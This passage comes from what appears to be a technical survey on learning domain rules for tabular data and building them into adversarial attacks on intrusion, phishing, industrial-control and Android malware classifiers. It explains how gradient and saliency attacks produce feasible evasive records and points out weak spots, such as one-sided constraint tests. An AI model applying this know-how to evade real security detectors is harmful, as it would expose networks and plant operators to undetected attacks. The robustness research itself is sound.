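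Xiao and colleagues still had good reasons to count pairs. The share of records involved in conflicts is too sensitive, because one bad record can conflict with all the others and raise it to 100 per cent. The number of records to remove describes the damage better, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Counting pairs also suits the way CaFA uses the rules. If 1 per cent of pairs violate a rule, then fixing $x'$ at a random training record gives a limit that rejects about 1 per cent of the training records on average. These rejections can add up over thousands of limits, so the whole rule set may reject far more than 1 per cent of genuine records.

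### Which rules to keep

FastADC can return tens of thousands of rules, and each one yields thousands of limits. Ben-Tov and colleagues select from them with four scores:

- *Succinctness* is higher for rules with fewer comparisons, on the principle that a short rule is less likely to fit an accident of the data.
- *Coverage* is a weighted average of how many of a rule's comparisons hold across the pairs. If two of three comparisons often hold together and the third then fails, the data have tested the rule many times.
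- *Pair violation* is the share of pairs that violate the rule.
- *Sample violation* is the share of records involved in at least one violation.

CaFA starts with a sample of 3,000 training records and the 10,000 most succinct rules, and ranks the rules by a weighted sum of the four scores. It then takes the highest-ranked rules and, for each one, chooses as $x'$ the training records whose limits hold for the most records. In most of the experiments it keeps 5,000 rules with one training record each, so 5,000 limits replace the 43.5 million in the phishing example.

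The miner's threshold counts only violating pairs. Including sample violation in the ranking partly makes up for this by lowering the rank of a rule whose few violating pairs are spread over many records.

Two parts of the procedure are weaker than the rest. First, the team chose the weights by looking at the rankings that different values produced, so the selection still depends on human judgement. Second, CaFA has no step in which an expert checks individual rules, although Chu and colleagues devised succinctness and coverage to help experts check for accidental ones. In their example table of eight people, nobody shares a first name with someone of the other gender, so first name appears to determine gender.

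The ranking used to choose $x'$ avoids absurd limits, such as the one that bans digits in all addresses of up to 200 characters, but it also favours limits that exclude very little. A limit that hardly ever applies scores very well because hardly any records violate it. In the digit example, setting $x'$ to the length of the shortest address in the data would score well, but the limit would constrain only addresses of that length.

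### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, which made the early algorithms slow. According to Livshits and colleagues, the first miner for soft denial constraints, by Chu's team, may run for days on a table with a million records.

FastADC saves time by storing a shorter code for each pair of records. A categorical feature needs one bit (same or different) instead of two, and a numerical feature needs two bits (less, equal or greater) instead of six. The program first gives every pair the same code, which means that all categories differ and every number in the first record is smaller. It then uses an index of which records hold each value to find the pairs where this code is wrong, and corrects only those.

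The largest test used a table of 675,000 voter records, which has about 456 billion ordered pairs but only 1,541 distinct sets of evidence. With a 1 per cent tolerance, FastADC took about 46 minutes on a four-core machine, while two earlier programs each took more than six hours. On a table with 70,859 records but 134 possible comparisons, FastADC finished in just over three minutes, and both earlier programs ran past the 24-hour limit.

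A stricter tolerance can produce more rules. On the same 134-comparison table, lowering the tolerance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raised the count from 21,987 to 74,754, because several longer rules can replace a short rule that fails the stricter limit. On the voter data, the count fell from 1,477 to 620, mostly because the rules that failed had no valid longer versions.

Another way to save time is to mine only a sample of the records. Livshits and colleagues found that mining 30 to 40 per cent of them gave nearly the same rules as mining the full table and cut the running time by as much as 90 per cent. This works for soft rules because they don't have to hold for every record the sample leaves out.

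Pena, Porto and Naumann (2022) used parallel processing and better pruning to speed up the mining further. In *Fast Algorithms for Denial Constraint Discovery*, they reported speeds up to ten times those of the miners they tested. But existing algorithms still take time that grows with the square of the number of records, as Martin, de Almeida and colleagues point out in *Discovering Approximate Denial Constraints in Large Databases*.

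*EviDC* (2026) updates existing rules when new records arrive. Its algorithm collects evidence only for the pairs that the new records affect, then finds and repairs the rules that have become invalid. If 1,000 records join a table of 100,000, about 201 million of the 10.2 billion ordered pairs are new, or 2 per cent. This would suit network data, where new traffic keeps arriving. However, *EviDC* defines the task without an error threshold, so its method does not directly replace CaFA's miner of soft rules.

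### Why CaFA compares like with like

CaFA restricts the comparisons further by comparing a feature only with the same feature in the other record, such as length with length. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose this restriction because comparing different features is mostly meaningless and because FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons. For $m$ features, Chu and colleagues count up to $6 \times 2m \times (2m-1)$ comparisons, which is 2,280 for ten features. Under CaFA's restriction, the ten features of the phishing data give 40 comparisons, because five are categorical and five are numerical.

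A rule can still link features by combining comparisons on several of them. But the rules cannot directly express that an address has fewer digits than characters, because that requires comparing two features of the same record. Lifting CaFA's restriction would not be enough, since every comparison in FastADC involves two different records. The mined rules can only approximate the dependency through limits of the kind shown above. When Ben-Tov and colleagues inspected their phishing rules, they found that the rules captured the coarse relationship between digits and length but missed subtler relationships between the shares of different kinds of links.

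Sums show what such an approximation can and cannot do. In the earlier credit table, where total debt is mortgage debt plus card debt, the following rule holds for every pair of correct records:

$$\neg\,(x.\text{mortgage} \leq x'.\text{mortgage} \,\wedge\, x.\text{card} \leq x'.\text{card} \,\wedge\, x.\text{total} > x'.\text{total})$$

If one record's mortgage and card debt are both no larger than another's, its total debt cannot be larger either. Suppose that one training record has a mortgage of 200,000 and card debt of 3,000, and another has 180,000 and 2,000. For an applicant who owes 190,000 and 2,500, the rule limits the total to at most 203,000, and the same rule with its inequalities reversed limits it to at least 182,000. The true total is 192,500, but an attack could raise the total alone to 200,000 without breaking either limit.

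## How are numerical and statistical dependencies learned?

Denial constraints need many limits to approximate the rule that total debt is mortgage debt plus card debt. Linear algebra can recover this rule from the records as a single equation. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for such equations in five datasets on loans, network traffic and water plants, using only records of the normal class, such as harmless traffic or undisturbed operation.

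### Equations from the null space

Suppose a network monitor records how many bytes each device receives (in), how many it sends (out) and the total:

| Total | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 |

We want three weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the columns zero in every record:

$$100c_1 + 60c_2 + 40c_3 = 0$$
$$70c_1 + 50c_2 + 20c_3 = 0$$
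$$90c_1 + 30c_2 + 60c_3 = 0$$

Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so we can set $c_1 = 1$. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives $40 + 40c_2 = 0$, so $c_2 = -1$. The first equation then gives $c_3 = -1$, and the third also holds, since $90 - 30 - 60 = 0$. The solution $c = (1, -1, -1)$ gives the dependency we were looking for, that total minus in minus out is zero.

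The null space of a matrix $X_+$ with one normal record per row is the set of all vectors $c$ with $X_+c = 0$. Each vector in a basis of this space gives one linear relation among the features. The method needs neither bins nor a list of candidate rules, and one vector can link any number of columns.

Small tables produce accidental linear relations. Five records with ten columns always satisfy at least five independent linear equations, whatever the numbers mean. Adding records removes these accidental relations, so Nishad and colleagues checked which relations remained as they increased the number of normal records. Some linear relations remained in all five datasets.

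The equation $X_+c = 0$ also has no constant term. If three shares always add up to 100, the weights (1, 1, 1) give 100 rather than zero, so the method misses the rule unless someone adds a column of ones to the table. Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, a common step before training a neural network, can introduce such a constant into a relation that had none. The null space also includes some relations that carry little information about the domain. A column that is zero in every record gives one such relation. Two one-hot codes give another, because each sums to 1 and the difference between the sums is always zero.

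### A tolerance with only one side

Sensors and rounding introduce small errors, so real records rarely satisfy an equation exactly. Nishad and colleagues therefore allow some slack. They compute the inner product $x^\top c$, which is the weighted sum from above, for every normal training record, and take the mean and standard deviation of the results. An altered record must then satisfy

$$(x+\delta)^\top c \;\leq\; \mathrm{IP}_{\text{mean}} + \mathrm{IP}_{\text{std}}$$

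Suppose that measurement errors in the byte counts give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is 2. Here is how the test treats three records:

| Total | In | Out | Total − in − out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | accepted |
| 103 | 50 | 50 | 3 | rejected |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | −100 | accepted |

The third record is absurd, but it passes because the test has an upper limit and no lower limit. Chance determines which side goes unchecked. The vector $(-1, 1, 1)$ is an equally good solution, and with it the test would reject a total of 97 and accept a total of a million.

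Adding an absolute value or a second inequality for the lower side would fix this. The paper describes the inner products in its results as magnitudes, but its constraint has no absolute value, and the appendix doesn't add one. The paper doesn't link to any code that would show whether the program checks both sides.

The upper limit is quite strict. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rule rejects the roughly 16 per cent of normal records whose errors are more than one standard deviation above the mean. The rule set is then neither sound nor complete, even though the underlying equation is correct.

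A further problem arises when a table has several relations. Nishad and colleagues suggest taking $c$ as the sum of the basis vectors, meaning a set of independent vectors from which all others in the null space can be built. Suppose the monitor also counts packets, and that packets equal requests plus replies. Adding the two relations gives

$$(\text{total} - \text{in} - \text{out}) + (\text{packets} - \text{requests} - \text{replies}) = 0$$

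A record whose total is 10 too high and whose packet count is 10 too low satisfies this equation but violates both original ones. It would pass even a two-sided test. Keeping each basis vector as a separate constraint avoids this problem, and the team's attack, which penalizes violations during the search, already handles several constraints at once.

### Anomalous is not the same as impossible

To validate the learned vector, Nishad and colleagues compare its average inner product on normal and anomalous records. These are the results for test data:

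| Dataset | Normal | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| IDS (network traffic) | 0.0036 | 0.0055 |
| IoMT (traffic of medical devices) | 0.0034 | 0.1310 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.0098 | 0.1687 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.0097 | 0.2327 |

In the last three datasets, the anomalous average is between 17 and 39 times the normal one. In the network data it is about 1.5 times the normal one, and in the loan data the two are equal.

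The team takes a large gap as a sign that the vector is a good constraint. But the anomalous records are genuine too, so a relation that every genuine record satisfies should give the same small value for both classes. This happens with the loans, where the amounts in a rejected application add up just as they do in an approved one. A large gap shows that the relation describes normal behaviour, and an attacker on a real network can produce traffic that departs from it. The water plants are a partial exception, because an intruder who falsifies a sensor reading can make the logged values inconsistent with the physics.

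Nishad and colleagues use only learned constraints for the two water plants, both learned and known constraints for the medical devices, and only known constraints for the loan and network data. The attacks on the water plants are therefore weakly constrained. SWaT has 51 features and WADI has 123, and if the summed vector is the only constraint, a single one-sided inequality represents all the physics of each plant.

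### Invariants from sensor data

Engineers who monitor industrial plants had already been mining such data for *invariants*, relationships between sensors and actuators that hold while the plant runs normally. For example, when a tank is full, its inlet valve is closed. Association rule mining, a technique first used to find products that shoppers buy together, can discover rules like this. *Attack Rules* (2021) gives the two scores that decide which rules to keep. The *support* of a set of values is the share of records that contain all of them. The *confidence* of a rule is

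$$C(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{S(X \cup Y)}{S(X)}$$

where $S(X \cup Y)$ is the share of records that contain the values in both $X$ and $Y$. Suppose that the tank is full in 200 of 1,000 readings, and that the valve is closed in 196 of those 200. The support of "full" is 20 per cent, the support of "full and closed" is 19.6 per cent, and the confidence of the rule is 98 per cent.

Confidence allows for exceptions, as soft denial constraints do. Support addresses a weakness of Valiant's elimination algorithm, which also keeps clauses that the data never tested. A rule with high support has applied in many records. However, a minimum support also excludes rare states. If an emergency valve opens in 5 of 1,000 readings, a minimum support of 1 per cent removes every rule about its opening. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid* (2022) describes this trade-off for electricity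 networks, in which a low threshold keeps very many value combinations, including uncommon ones, and a high threshold keeps only a few.

*Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), a survey, describes several studies that applied the method to one water treatment plant. The first study mined rules only about pairs of devices. Later studies used a different algorithm, FP-Growth, and found a more exhaustive set of invariants, some within one stage of the process and others between stages. Engineers then installed the invariants in the plant as monitors to detect attacks.

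A plant's log has a value for every sensor in every row, whereas a shopping basket contains only some products, so rules about sensors have to refer to states or ranges rather than presence. *Three-layer Approach to Detect Anomalies in Industrial Environments based on Machine Learning* (2020) mines rules with numerical ranges from data on a simulated chemical plant. It also adds each sensor's two previous values to the row, for 156 features in all, so that a rule can cover change over time, such as how far a level can fall between two readings. None of the methods described so far can cover such changes with unmodified records.

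The rules in that study predict faults, and the number of rules per fault varies widely. Two faults have more than 23,000 rules each, and three others have 9, 8 and 3.

The meaning of a mined rule depends on the records it was mined from. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies the same technique to records of attacks on the SWaT plant, collected over four days, to generate further attack scenarios. Its rules describe which values occur together during an attack, so an evaluator who enforced them as constraints would require altered records to look like known attacks.

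### Correlated features in Android apps

Malware detectors for Android phones often describe an app with thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function. Many of these features occur together. For example, an app that sends text messages contains a call to the phone's messaging function and requests permission to send messages. *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification* (Bostani, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) learns such dependencies from correlations. The paper's final version, from December 2024, is a chapter of Bostani's dissertation, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (2025).

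For their main experiments, the team represented about 122,000 training apps by the 10,000 features that best separate malware from harmless apps. They computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no features, for each of the roughly 50 million pairs, which took more than ten hours. They then define two kinds of dependency:

- *Perfect* dependencies join features with a correlation of exactly 1. Either all of them are in an app or none are.
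- *Relatively strong* dependencies join each feature to others that often appear with it. At least one of these companions must be present.

To find the second kind, the team uses an optimum-path forest, a method that divides a graph into trees. Every feature is a point in the graph, and the line between two features carries their correlation as its weight. From each group of features with correlations above 0.9, the program picks one at random as a *prototype*, the root of a future tree. It then assigns every other feature to a prototype. A path between them is only as strong as its weakest link, and the feature joins the prototype that it can reach by the strongest path:

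$$\text{Cost}(f_a) = \max_{\text{prototypes } p}\ \max_{\text{paths from } p \text{ to } f_a}\ \min\{\text{correlations along the path}\}$$

Suppose A and B are prototypes, and feature C has a correlation of 0.3 with A and 0.4 with B. A fourth feature, D, has a correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.7 with C. C joins A's tree because the weakest link on the path from A through D to C is 0.7, which is stronger than C's direct link of 0.4 to B. If only direct links counted, C would join B's tree.

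This lets the method follow chains of related features, but it makes A a companion of C even though the two are only weakly correlated. The method also assigns every feature to a tree, so even a feature that depends on no others gets companions.

To add a feature, an attack that obeys these dependencies first adds all of the feature's perfect partners. It then adds one companion from the same tree, choosing the one that helps the attack most, for example the one with the largest gradient. Adding a feature with two perfect partners therefore takes up to four changes. All of them count towards the budget, and the attack skips the feature if they would exceed it. When features are counts instead of yes-or-no values, a regression model trained on real apps predicts a plausible value for each companion.

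As printed, the algorithm doesn't repeat the procedure for the companion, so if the companion has perfect partners of its own, the finished record can lack them and break a perfect dependency.

Correlation also has no direction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 apps, 100 request permission to send messages, 50 of these call the messaging function, and no app calls it without the permission. The rule "the call requires the permission" then holds without exception, but the phi coefficient is only 0.69, because half the apps with the permission never make the call. The forest therefore replaces the strict one-way rule with a weaker one, which any other companion feature in the tree can satisfy. An association rule would preserve the strict rule, with a confidence of 100 per cent. The forest also cannot express that two features exclude each other, since its rules can only require a feature to appear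 with another.

Bostani's team tested the dependencies by comparing two attacks. One inserts code from real apps into malware, so it yields working programs. The other, PGD, ignores the dependencies. On average, 73.8 per cent of the features added by the first attack satisfied the learned dependencies, compared with 44.6 per cent for PGD. The dependencies therefore carry information about apps, but about a quarter of the features that came with real code still violated them. The forest seems to work better than simply selecting a fixed number of the most-correlated features. A detector hardened with altered records that obeyed the forest's dependencies resisted 82.9 per cent of attacks, compared with 69.4 per cent at best for the simpler method.

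### Encoders and generative models

Another approach does without explicit rules and asks how likely a record is. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call an altered record $x^*$ of class $y$ consistent if

$$P(X = x^* \mid y) > \epsilon$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$. Their example is a record with a year of birth later than the year of death. Both years are ordinary on their own, but the combination has a probability of zero. If we knew the true distribution, this one condition would cover every dependency, whatever its form.

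Even then, the threshold would be hard to choose, because a low probability doesn't make a record impossible. With 30 independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be yes as no, every possible record has a probability of about one in a billion. A threshold above that rejects everything. In real data, a threshold high enough to exclude most impossible records may also exclude unusual but genuine ones.

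The true distribution is unknown, of course, and Mathov and colleagues point out that estimating it is not trivial. Their implementation replaces it with an *encoder*, a neural network $f$ that turns each record into a short list of numbers. The attack then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{M}(x^*), y) + \lVert f(x) - f(x^*) \rVert_2$$

where $\tilde{M}$ is the team's own copy of the target model. The first term rewards misclassification. The second keeps the encoded record close to the encoded original, in the hope that nearby points are consistent.

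How well this works depends on what the encoder has learned. Its training uses a triplet loss, which takes a record, a second record of the same class and a third of another class, and adjusts the network until the first two are closer together than the first and third. This teaches the encoder what separates the classes. If the order of the birth and death years does not help predict whether a customer repays a loan, training does not push the encoder to represent it, and an attack can reverse the two years with almost no penalty. Compression makes this more likely, because the encoder for the loan data reduces 52 features to four numbers, so very different records must share nearly the same code.

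After each step, the attack also moves every feature back into its own permitted range. Mathov and colleagues note that this ensures a nonzero probability for each value, but not for the whole record. The attack therefore guarantees that records satisfy the structure constraints, but only pushes them towards satisfying the relation constraints. The team leaves measuring how well the correlations survive to future work, so its success rates of 94 to nearly 100 per cent against its own model are not feasible success rates in the sense used here.

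Preparing the data also hides some dependencies. Where several features had correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, the team kept one at random and dropped the rest. An attack on the reduced table cannot break these strongest relationships, because only one of the features in each remains. An attacker submitting the altered record to a real system would still have to fill in the missing columns consistently.

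Generative models can also turn a code back into a record. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a *decoder* trained to reconstruct the original record from its code. The attack changes the code, and the decoder produces the altered record from it. All columns then change together, in ways that resemble the training data. The attack is meant to produce records that are statistically indistinguishable from the input data.

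That property is weaker than compliance. A decoder might return a total of 100.2, with 60.1 in and 40.3 out. The parts add up to 100.4, so the record breaks the equation, but it is so close to the real data that a statistical test would barely detect the error. A decoder can also produce mixtures. If the attack moves a code from the region of TCP flows towards the region of UDP flows, it may pass through points that correspond to neither, and nothing in the training data determines what the decoder should return there.

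Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish *feasible* records, which obey the rules of their domain, from *plausible* ones, which look realistic to somebody who knows the data. Generative models learn plausibility. The record with 100.2 bytes is plausible but infeasible, and the web address with 64 characters and 63 digits is feasible but implausible. An attacker who only has to pass an automatic check of the rules could use the web address, but a generative model would steer the attack away from it and make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

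Some statistical methods fall between equations and full generative models. Mathov and colleagues cite Kanamori and others, who used the Mahalanobis distance to advise people how to change a model's decision, for instance on a loan. This distance measures how far a record is from the average, and counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the data vary little. In the byte table, records never vary in the direction $(1, -1, -1)$, so even a slight step that way would make the distance very large. Unlike the one-sided test of Nishad and colleagues, the distance penalizes totals that are too low as much as totals that are too high. But it describes the data with averages and linear correlations, so it can't represent a rule that applies only to UDP flows.

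### Three dependencies, four methods

The differences are easiest to see on dependencies of three kinds: an exclusion, an inequality and a sum.

| Method | A UDP flow has no TCP flags | An address has no more digits than characters | Total = in + out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null space | No, since the rule is conditional | No, since it finds only equations | Exactly, up to measurement error, if the test has two sides |
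| Association rules | Yes, if UDP flows are common enough | Roughly, through ranges | Roughly, through ranges |
| Optimum-path forest | No, since it never forbids a combination | No, though regression can predict a typical digit count | No, since it compares features in pairs |
| Generative model | Makes violations unlikely | Makes violations unlikely | Approximately |

Pairwise correlation is especially poor at detecting sums. If bytes in and bytes out vary independently and by similar amounts, each has a correlation of only about 0.7 with the total, although the two together determine it completely.

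No method in the table covers all three columns exactly, but the first three produce explicit rules, so an evaluator can combine them. The evaluator could take equations from the null space and conditional rules from association mining, and a program could then identify which rule an altered record breaks. A generative model gives at most a score for the whole record, which doesn't identify the features a solver needs to repair.

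## How are learned rules built into gradient-based attacks?

PGD moves each feature in the direction that raises the model's loss, and its formula does not include the rule set $T$. Researchers have modified the attack to account for rules in four ways. They subtract a penalty for broken rules from the loss, adjust each rule's weight during the attack, change so few features that most rules cannot be broken, or use a generative model between steps to move the record back towards realistic data. Most of these designs work with rules from any source, as long as a program can compute from each rule which way to move the record.

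### Penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced C-PGD, short for constrained PGD. It replaces each rule with a penalty, a number that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and positive when it doesn't. In this table, $a$ and $b$ can be features, constants or arithmetic combinations of them, and $\tau$ is a tiny positive number:

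| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \leq b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b+\tau)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $b_1, \dots, b_k$ | the smallest $\lvert a-b_i \rvert$ |
| rule A and rule B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| rule A or rule B | the smaller of the two penalties |

"And" becomes a sum because a sum of penalties is zero only if both are zero. "Or" becomes a minimum because satisfying one of the rules is enough. The attack then looks for a change within the budget that maximizes the loss minus all the penalties, and each step is

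$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(R\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L - \textstyle\sum_i \nabla_x\, \text{penalty}_i\big)\big)\Big)$$

where $R$ is a repair function for rules that the gradient leaves out.

The gradients of the loss and the penalty often point in opposite directions. For example, the impossible web address with 63 characters and 64 digits breaks the rule that digits cannot outnumber characters, so its penalty is $\max(0, 64-63) = 1$. The penalty's gradient is −1 for length and +1 for digits, since a longer address or fewer digits would reduce it. Suppose the loss's gradient is −0.4 for length and +0.3 for digits. Subtracting the penalty's gradient gives +0.6 and −0.7, so changing each feature by one in these directions gives 64 characters and 63 digits, which is allowed. The penalty is now zero, so the next step follows only the loss and returns to 63 and 64.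 The attack keeps alternating between the two, so every second record is impossible.

Now suppose the loss has a steeper gradient, −2 for length and +1.5 for digits. The combined gradient is −1 and +0.5, so the attack keeps shortening the address and adding digits. The penalty grows with each step, but its gradient is the same whether the number of digits exceeds the length by 1 or by 50, so the attack never reverses direction. Multiplying the penalty by 3 would reverse both signs of the combined gradient. The right weight therefore depends on how steep the model's loss is, which differs between models and between records.

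Rules can also conflict. Suppose a flow has 70 bytes in, 50 bytes out and a total of 100. One rule requires the total to equal the sum of the two, and another caps it at 90. The first rule pushes the total up, the second pushes it down just as hard, and the two effects cancel. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's complete failure on the botnet dataset to such conflicts, since its 360 rules add 360 terms to the objective.

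### Which learned rules fit into the gradient

C-PGD puts only *convex* penalties in the gradient. A penalty is convex if its value halfway between any two records is at most the average of its values at those records. The penalty for an equation from the null space, $\lvert x^\top c \rvert$, is convex, so C-PGD can use it directly.

Logical rules usually fail the test. For example, the mined limit "an address of at most 20 characters has at most 10 digits" means "more than 20 characters, or at most 10 digits", which gives the penalty

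$$\min\big(\max(0,\ 20-\text{length}+\tau),\ \max(0,\ \text{digits}-10)\big)$$

An address with 22 characters and 16 digits satisfies the limit, and so does one with 14 characters and 10 digits. But the address halfway between them, with 18 characters and 13 digits, has a penalty of about 2. Any denial constraint with two or more comparisons is an "or" statement in this sense, and so are the clauses Valiant's algorithm learns.

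For rules like these, C-PGD relies on the repair function $R$, which changes features directly after each step. Such a function also suits complicated equations. In the loan data, the monthly installment follows from the amount $A$, the interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{installment} = A \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has an installment of about 332. If an attack step raises the loan to 11,000, a repair function can recompute the installment as 365.

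The restriction to convex penalties is stricter than a gradient method needs, since PGD works on neural network losses, which aren't convex either. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran C-PGD with their mined denial constraints as penalties, with a weight of 0.1. The gradient of an "or" penalty comes only from the part that is closest to being satisfied. For the address with 18 characters and 13 digits, it increases the length and doesn't change the number of digits, even if reducing the digits would help the attack more.

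Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy later developed CAPGD, a successor that keeps the penalties but changes how the attack moves. It starts with a large step, shortens it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. Each step also carries over part of the previous movement, and during the attack a repair function adjusts the example so that the equations hold again. Shorter steps reduce the bouncing in the web address example, but they can't resolve a conflict between two rules that pull equally hard.

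### Multipliers

The attack by Nishad and colleagues, CAP, adjusts the weight of each rule while it runs. It looks for the smallest change, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, that satisfies every rule and makes the model err. Each rule has the form $g_j(x+\delta) \leq b_j$, and the requirement that the model misclassify the record is one more constraint of the same form. CAP combines them in an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard tool for optimization under constraints:

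$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \sum_j \Big(\lambda_j v_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j v_j^2\Big), \qquad v_j = \max\big(g_j(x+\delta) - b_j,\ -\lambda_j/\rho_j\big)$$

When the record breaks rule $j$, $v_j$ is the size of the violation. The *multiplier* $\lambda_j$ and the penalty parameter $\rho_j$ are both weights for that rule. CAP repeats three updates:

1. **Primal step.** Change the record to reduce $\mathcal{L}$: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$.
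2. **Dual step.** Change the multipliers: $\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j + \rho_j v_j$. A multiplier grows while the record breaks its rule and shrinks, but never below zero, once the record satisfies the rule with room to spare.
3. **Penalty growth.** Every few iterations, multiply $\rho_j$ by a fixed factor greater than 1 for each rule that the record still breaks, up to a cap such as 10,000.

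To see why the multipliers help, suppose the rest of the objective pulls a record past a limit with a constant force of 2, and let $v$ be the distance past the limit. C-PGD's penalty pulls back with a constant force, and a force of 1 is too weak to bring the record back, as in the web address example. A squared penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$ pulls back with a force of $\rho v$, so the record stops where $v = 2/\rho$, which is 2 units past the limit for $\rho = 1$ and 0.02 units for $\rho = 100$. A larger $\rho$ reduces the violation without removing it, and a very large $\rho$ makes the steps unstable.

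With a multiplier, $\rho = 1$ is enough. The record first comes to rest at $v = 2$, and the dual step then raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 2. The multiplier now cancels the pull by itself, so the record comes to rest at $v = 0$, exactly on the limit. (CAP takes only one primal step before each dual step, so it approaches this balance gradually.)

CAP thus finds a weight for each rule, which a C-PGD user would have to guess. But it still needs a step size, a growth factor, an interval between increases and an upper limit. Nishad and colleagues suggest tuning the first two by cross-validation, but they don't measure whether CAP takes less total effort than a fixed penalty. The published pseudocode for attacks on single records appears to contain a misprint. It sets $\rho_j$ to the larger of the upper limit and the increased value instead of the smaller, which would raise every $\rho_j$ to the limit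 at the first update.

The same scheme can produce a *universal perturbation*, a single change that an attacker can add to many records of one class. Each pair of record and rule has its own multiplier, so 400 records and 10 rules need 4,000 multipliers, which a graphics processor can update in parallel. Learning one universal perturbation took CAP less than 20 seconds on each of five datasets, while two older methods took between 284 and 883 seconds. CAP returns the perturbation from the iteration with the highest feasible success rate on the training records, so a bad final step does not affect the result.

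Nishad and colleagues require only that each $g_j$ be differentiable, so a rule can be non-linear or non-convex. A learned equation can be written as two opposite inequalities. Categories and whole numbers fit less well. CAP's pseudocode does not round counts or restore one-hot codes, so it can return a flow with 3.4 packets unless another procedure corrects this.

### Why fewer changes break fewer dependencies

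PGD changes every feature that has a nonzero gradient. Suppose a table has ten features and one rule for each of the 45 pairs. An attack that changes one feature puts the nine rules that involve it at risk, and the other 36 still hold because the original record satisfied them. The number of rules at risk rises to 17 when the attack changes two features, 24 when it changes three, and 45 when it changes all ten.

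The clauses from Valiant's algorithm are even easier to satisfy, since a clause holds as long as the record matches it in one feature. Sheatsley and colleagues compared PGD with an attack that changes one feature per step. After ten steps, nearly 60 per cent of PGD's records broke a learned rule, compared with at most 10 per cent of the other attack's.

An attack that changes as few columns as possible works well for exclusions and inequalities with some slack but poorly for sums, because changing only one column of a sum always breaks the equation.

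### Attacks that choose one feature at a time

Sheatsley and colleagues published the earliest of these attacks with learned rules, the Adaptive JSMA, in 2020. It builds on the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack by Papernot and others. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each feature affects the model's score for each class. JSMA uses it to find the feature with the most influence, changes that feature, and repeats.

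In the original JSMA, the attacker decides in advance whether to raise or lower features. The adaptive version can do either. A feature qualifies if its effect on the target class and its total effect on the other classes have opposite signs, because moving it in one direction raises the target's score and lowers the others' combined score.

The learned rules limit which features the attack may choose. When the attack switches a flow to another protocol, it removes from its search every column that the new protocol doesn't allow.

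The same group's Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP) of 2021 turns the test for opposite signs into a score. With $J_{j,i}$ for the effect of feature $i$ on class $j$, and $t$ for the target class, the score is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } J_{t,i} \text{ and } \sum_{j\neq t} J_{j,i} \text{ have the same sign} \\ J_{t,i} \cdot \Big|\sum_{j\neq t} J_{j,i}\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

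The attack picks the feature with the largest $|S_i|$ and moves it by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $S_i$. Suppose that an attacker wants a flow to pass as harmless, and that three features have these effects:

| Feature | Effect on "harmless" | Total effect on other classes | $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bytes sent | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Error rate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

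The attack lowers the number of bytes sent. The error rate has the largest effect on the target class, but raising it would also raise the scores of the other classes. In the experiments, one step either moved a continuous feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 or switched a category.

While CSP runs, it also keeps each feature within the range observed in the data for the record's true class. For example, if denial-of-service traffic always has a high packet rate, the altered flow must have one too. Sheatsley and colleagues use this restriction to preserve the malicious behaviour when nobody can rebuild the original traffic from its features. A solver applies the learned clauses only after the attack has finished, so they don't affect which features CSP chooses.

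### TabPGD and its extension CWL0

CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, also leaves the learned rules to a solver. Before that it runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that respects the type of each column. TabPGD measures every change relative to the feature's range $R_i$, so the budget is

$$|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon R_i$$

The team set $\varepsilon$ to 1/30 of each feature's range. If address lengths have a range of 240 characters, the attack may change a length by up to 8 characters. It may change a share of links, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.033. Plain PGD would allow the same absolute change to both features.

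TabPGD starts from a random point within the budget and takes up to 100 steps. In each one it updates the columns by type:

- **Continuous features** move by $\alpha R_i$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- **Whole-number features** move in the same way, and TabPGD then rounds them.
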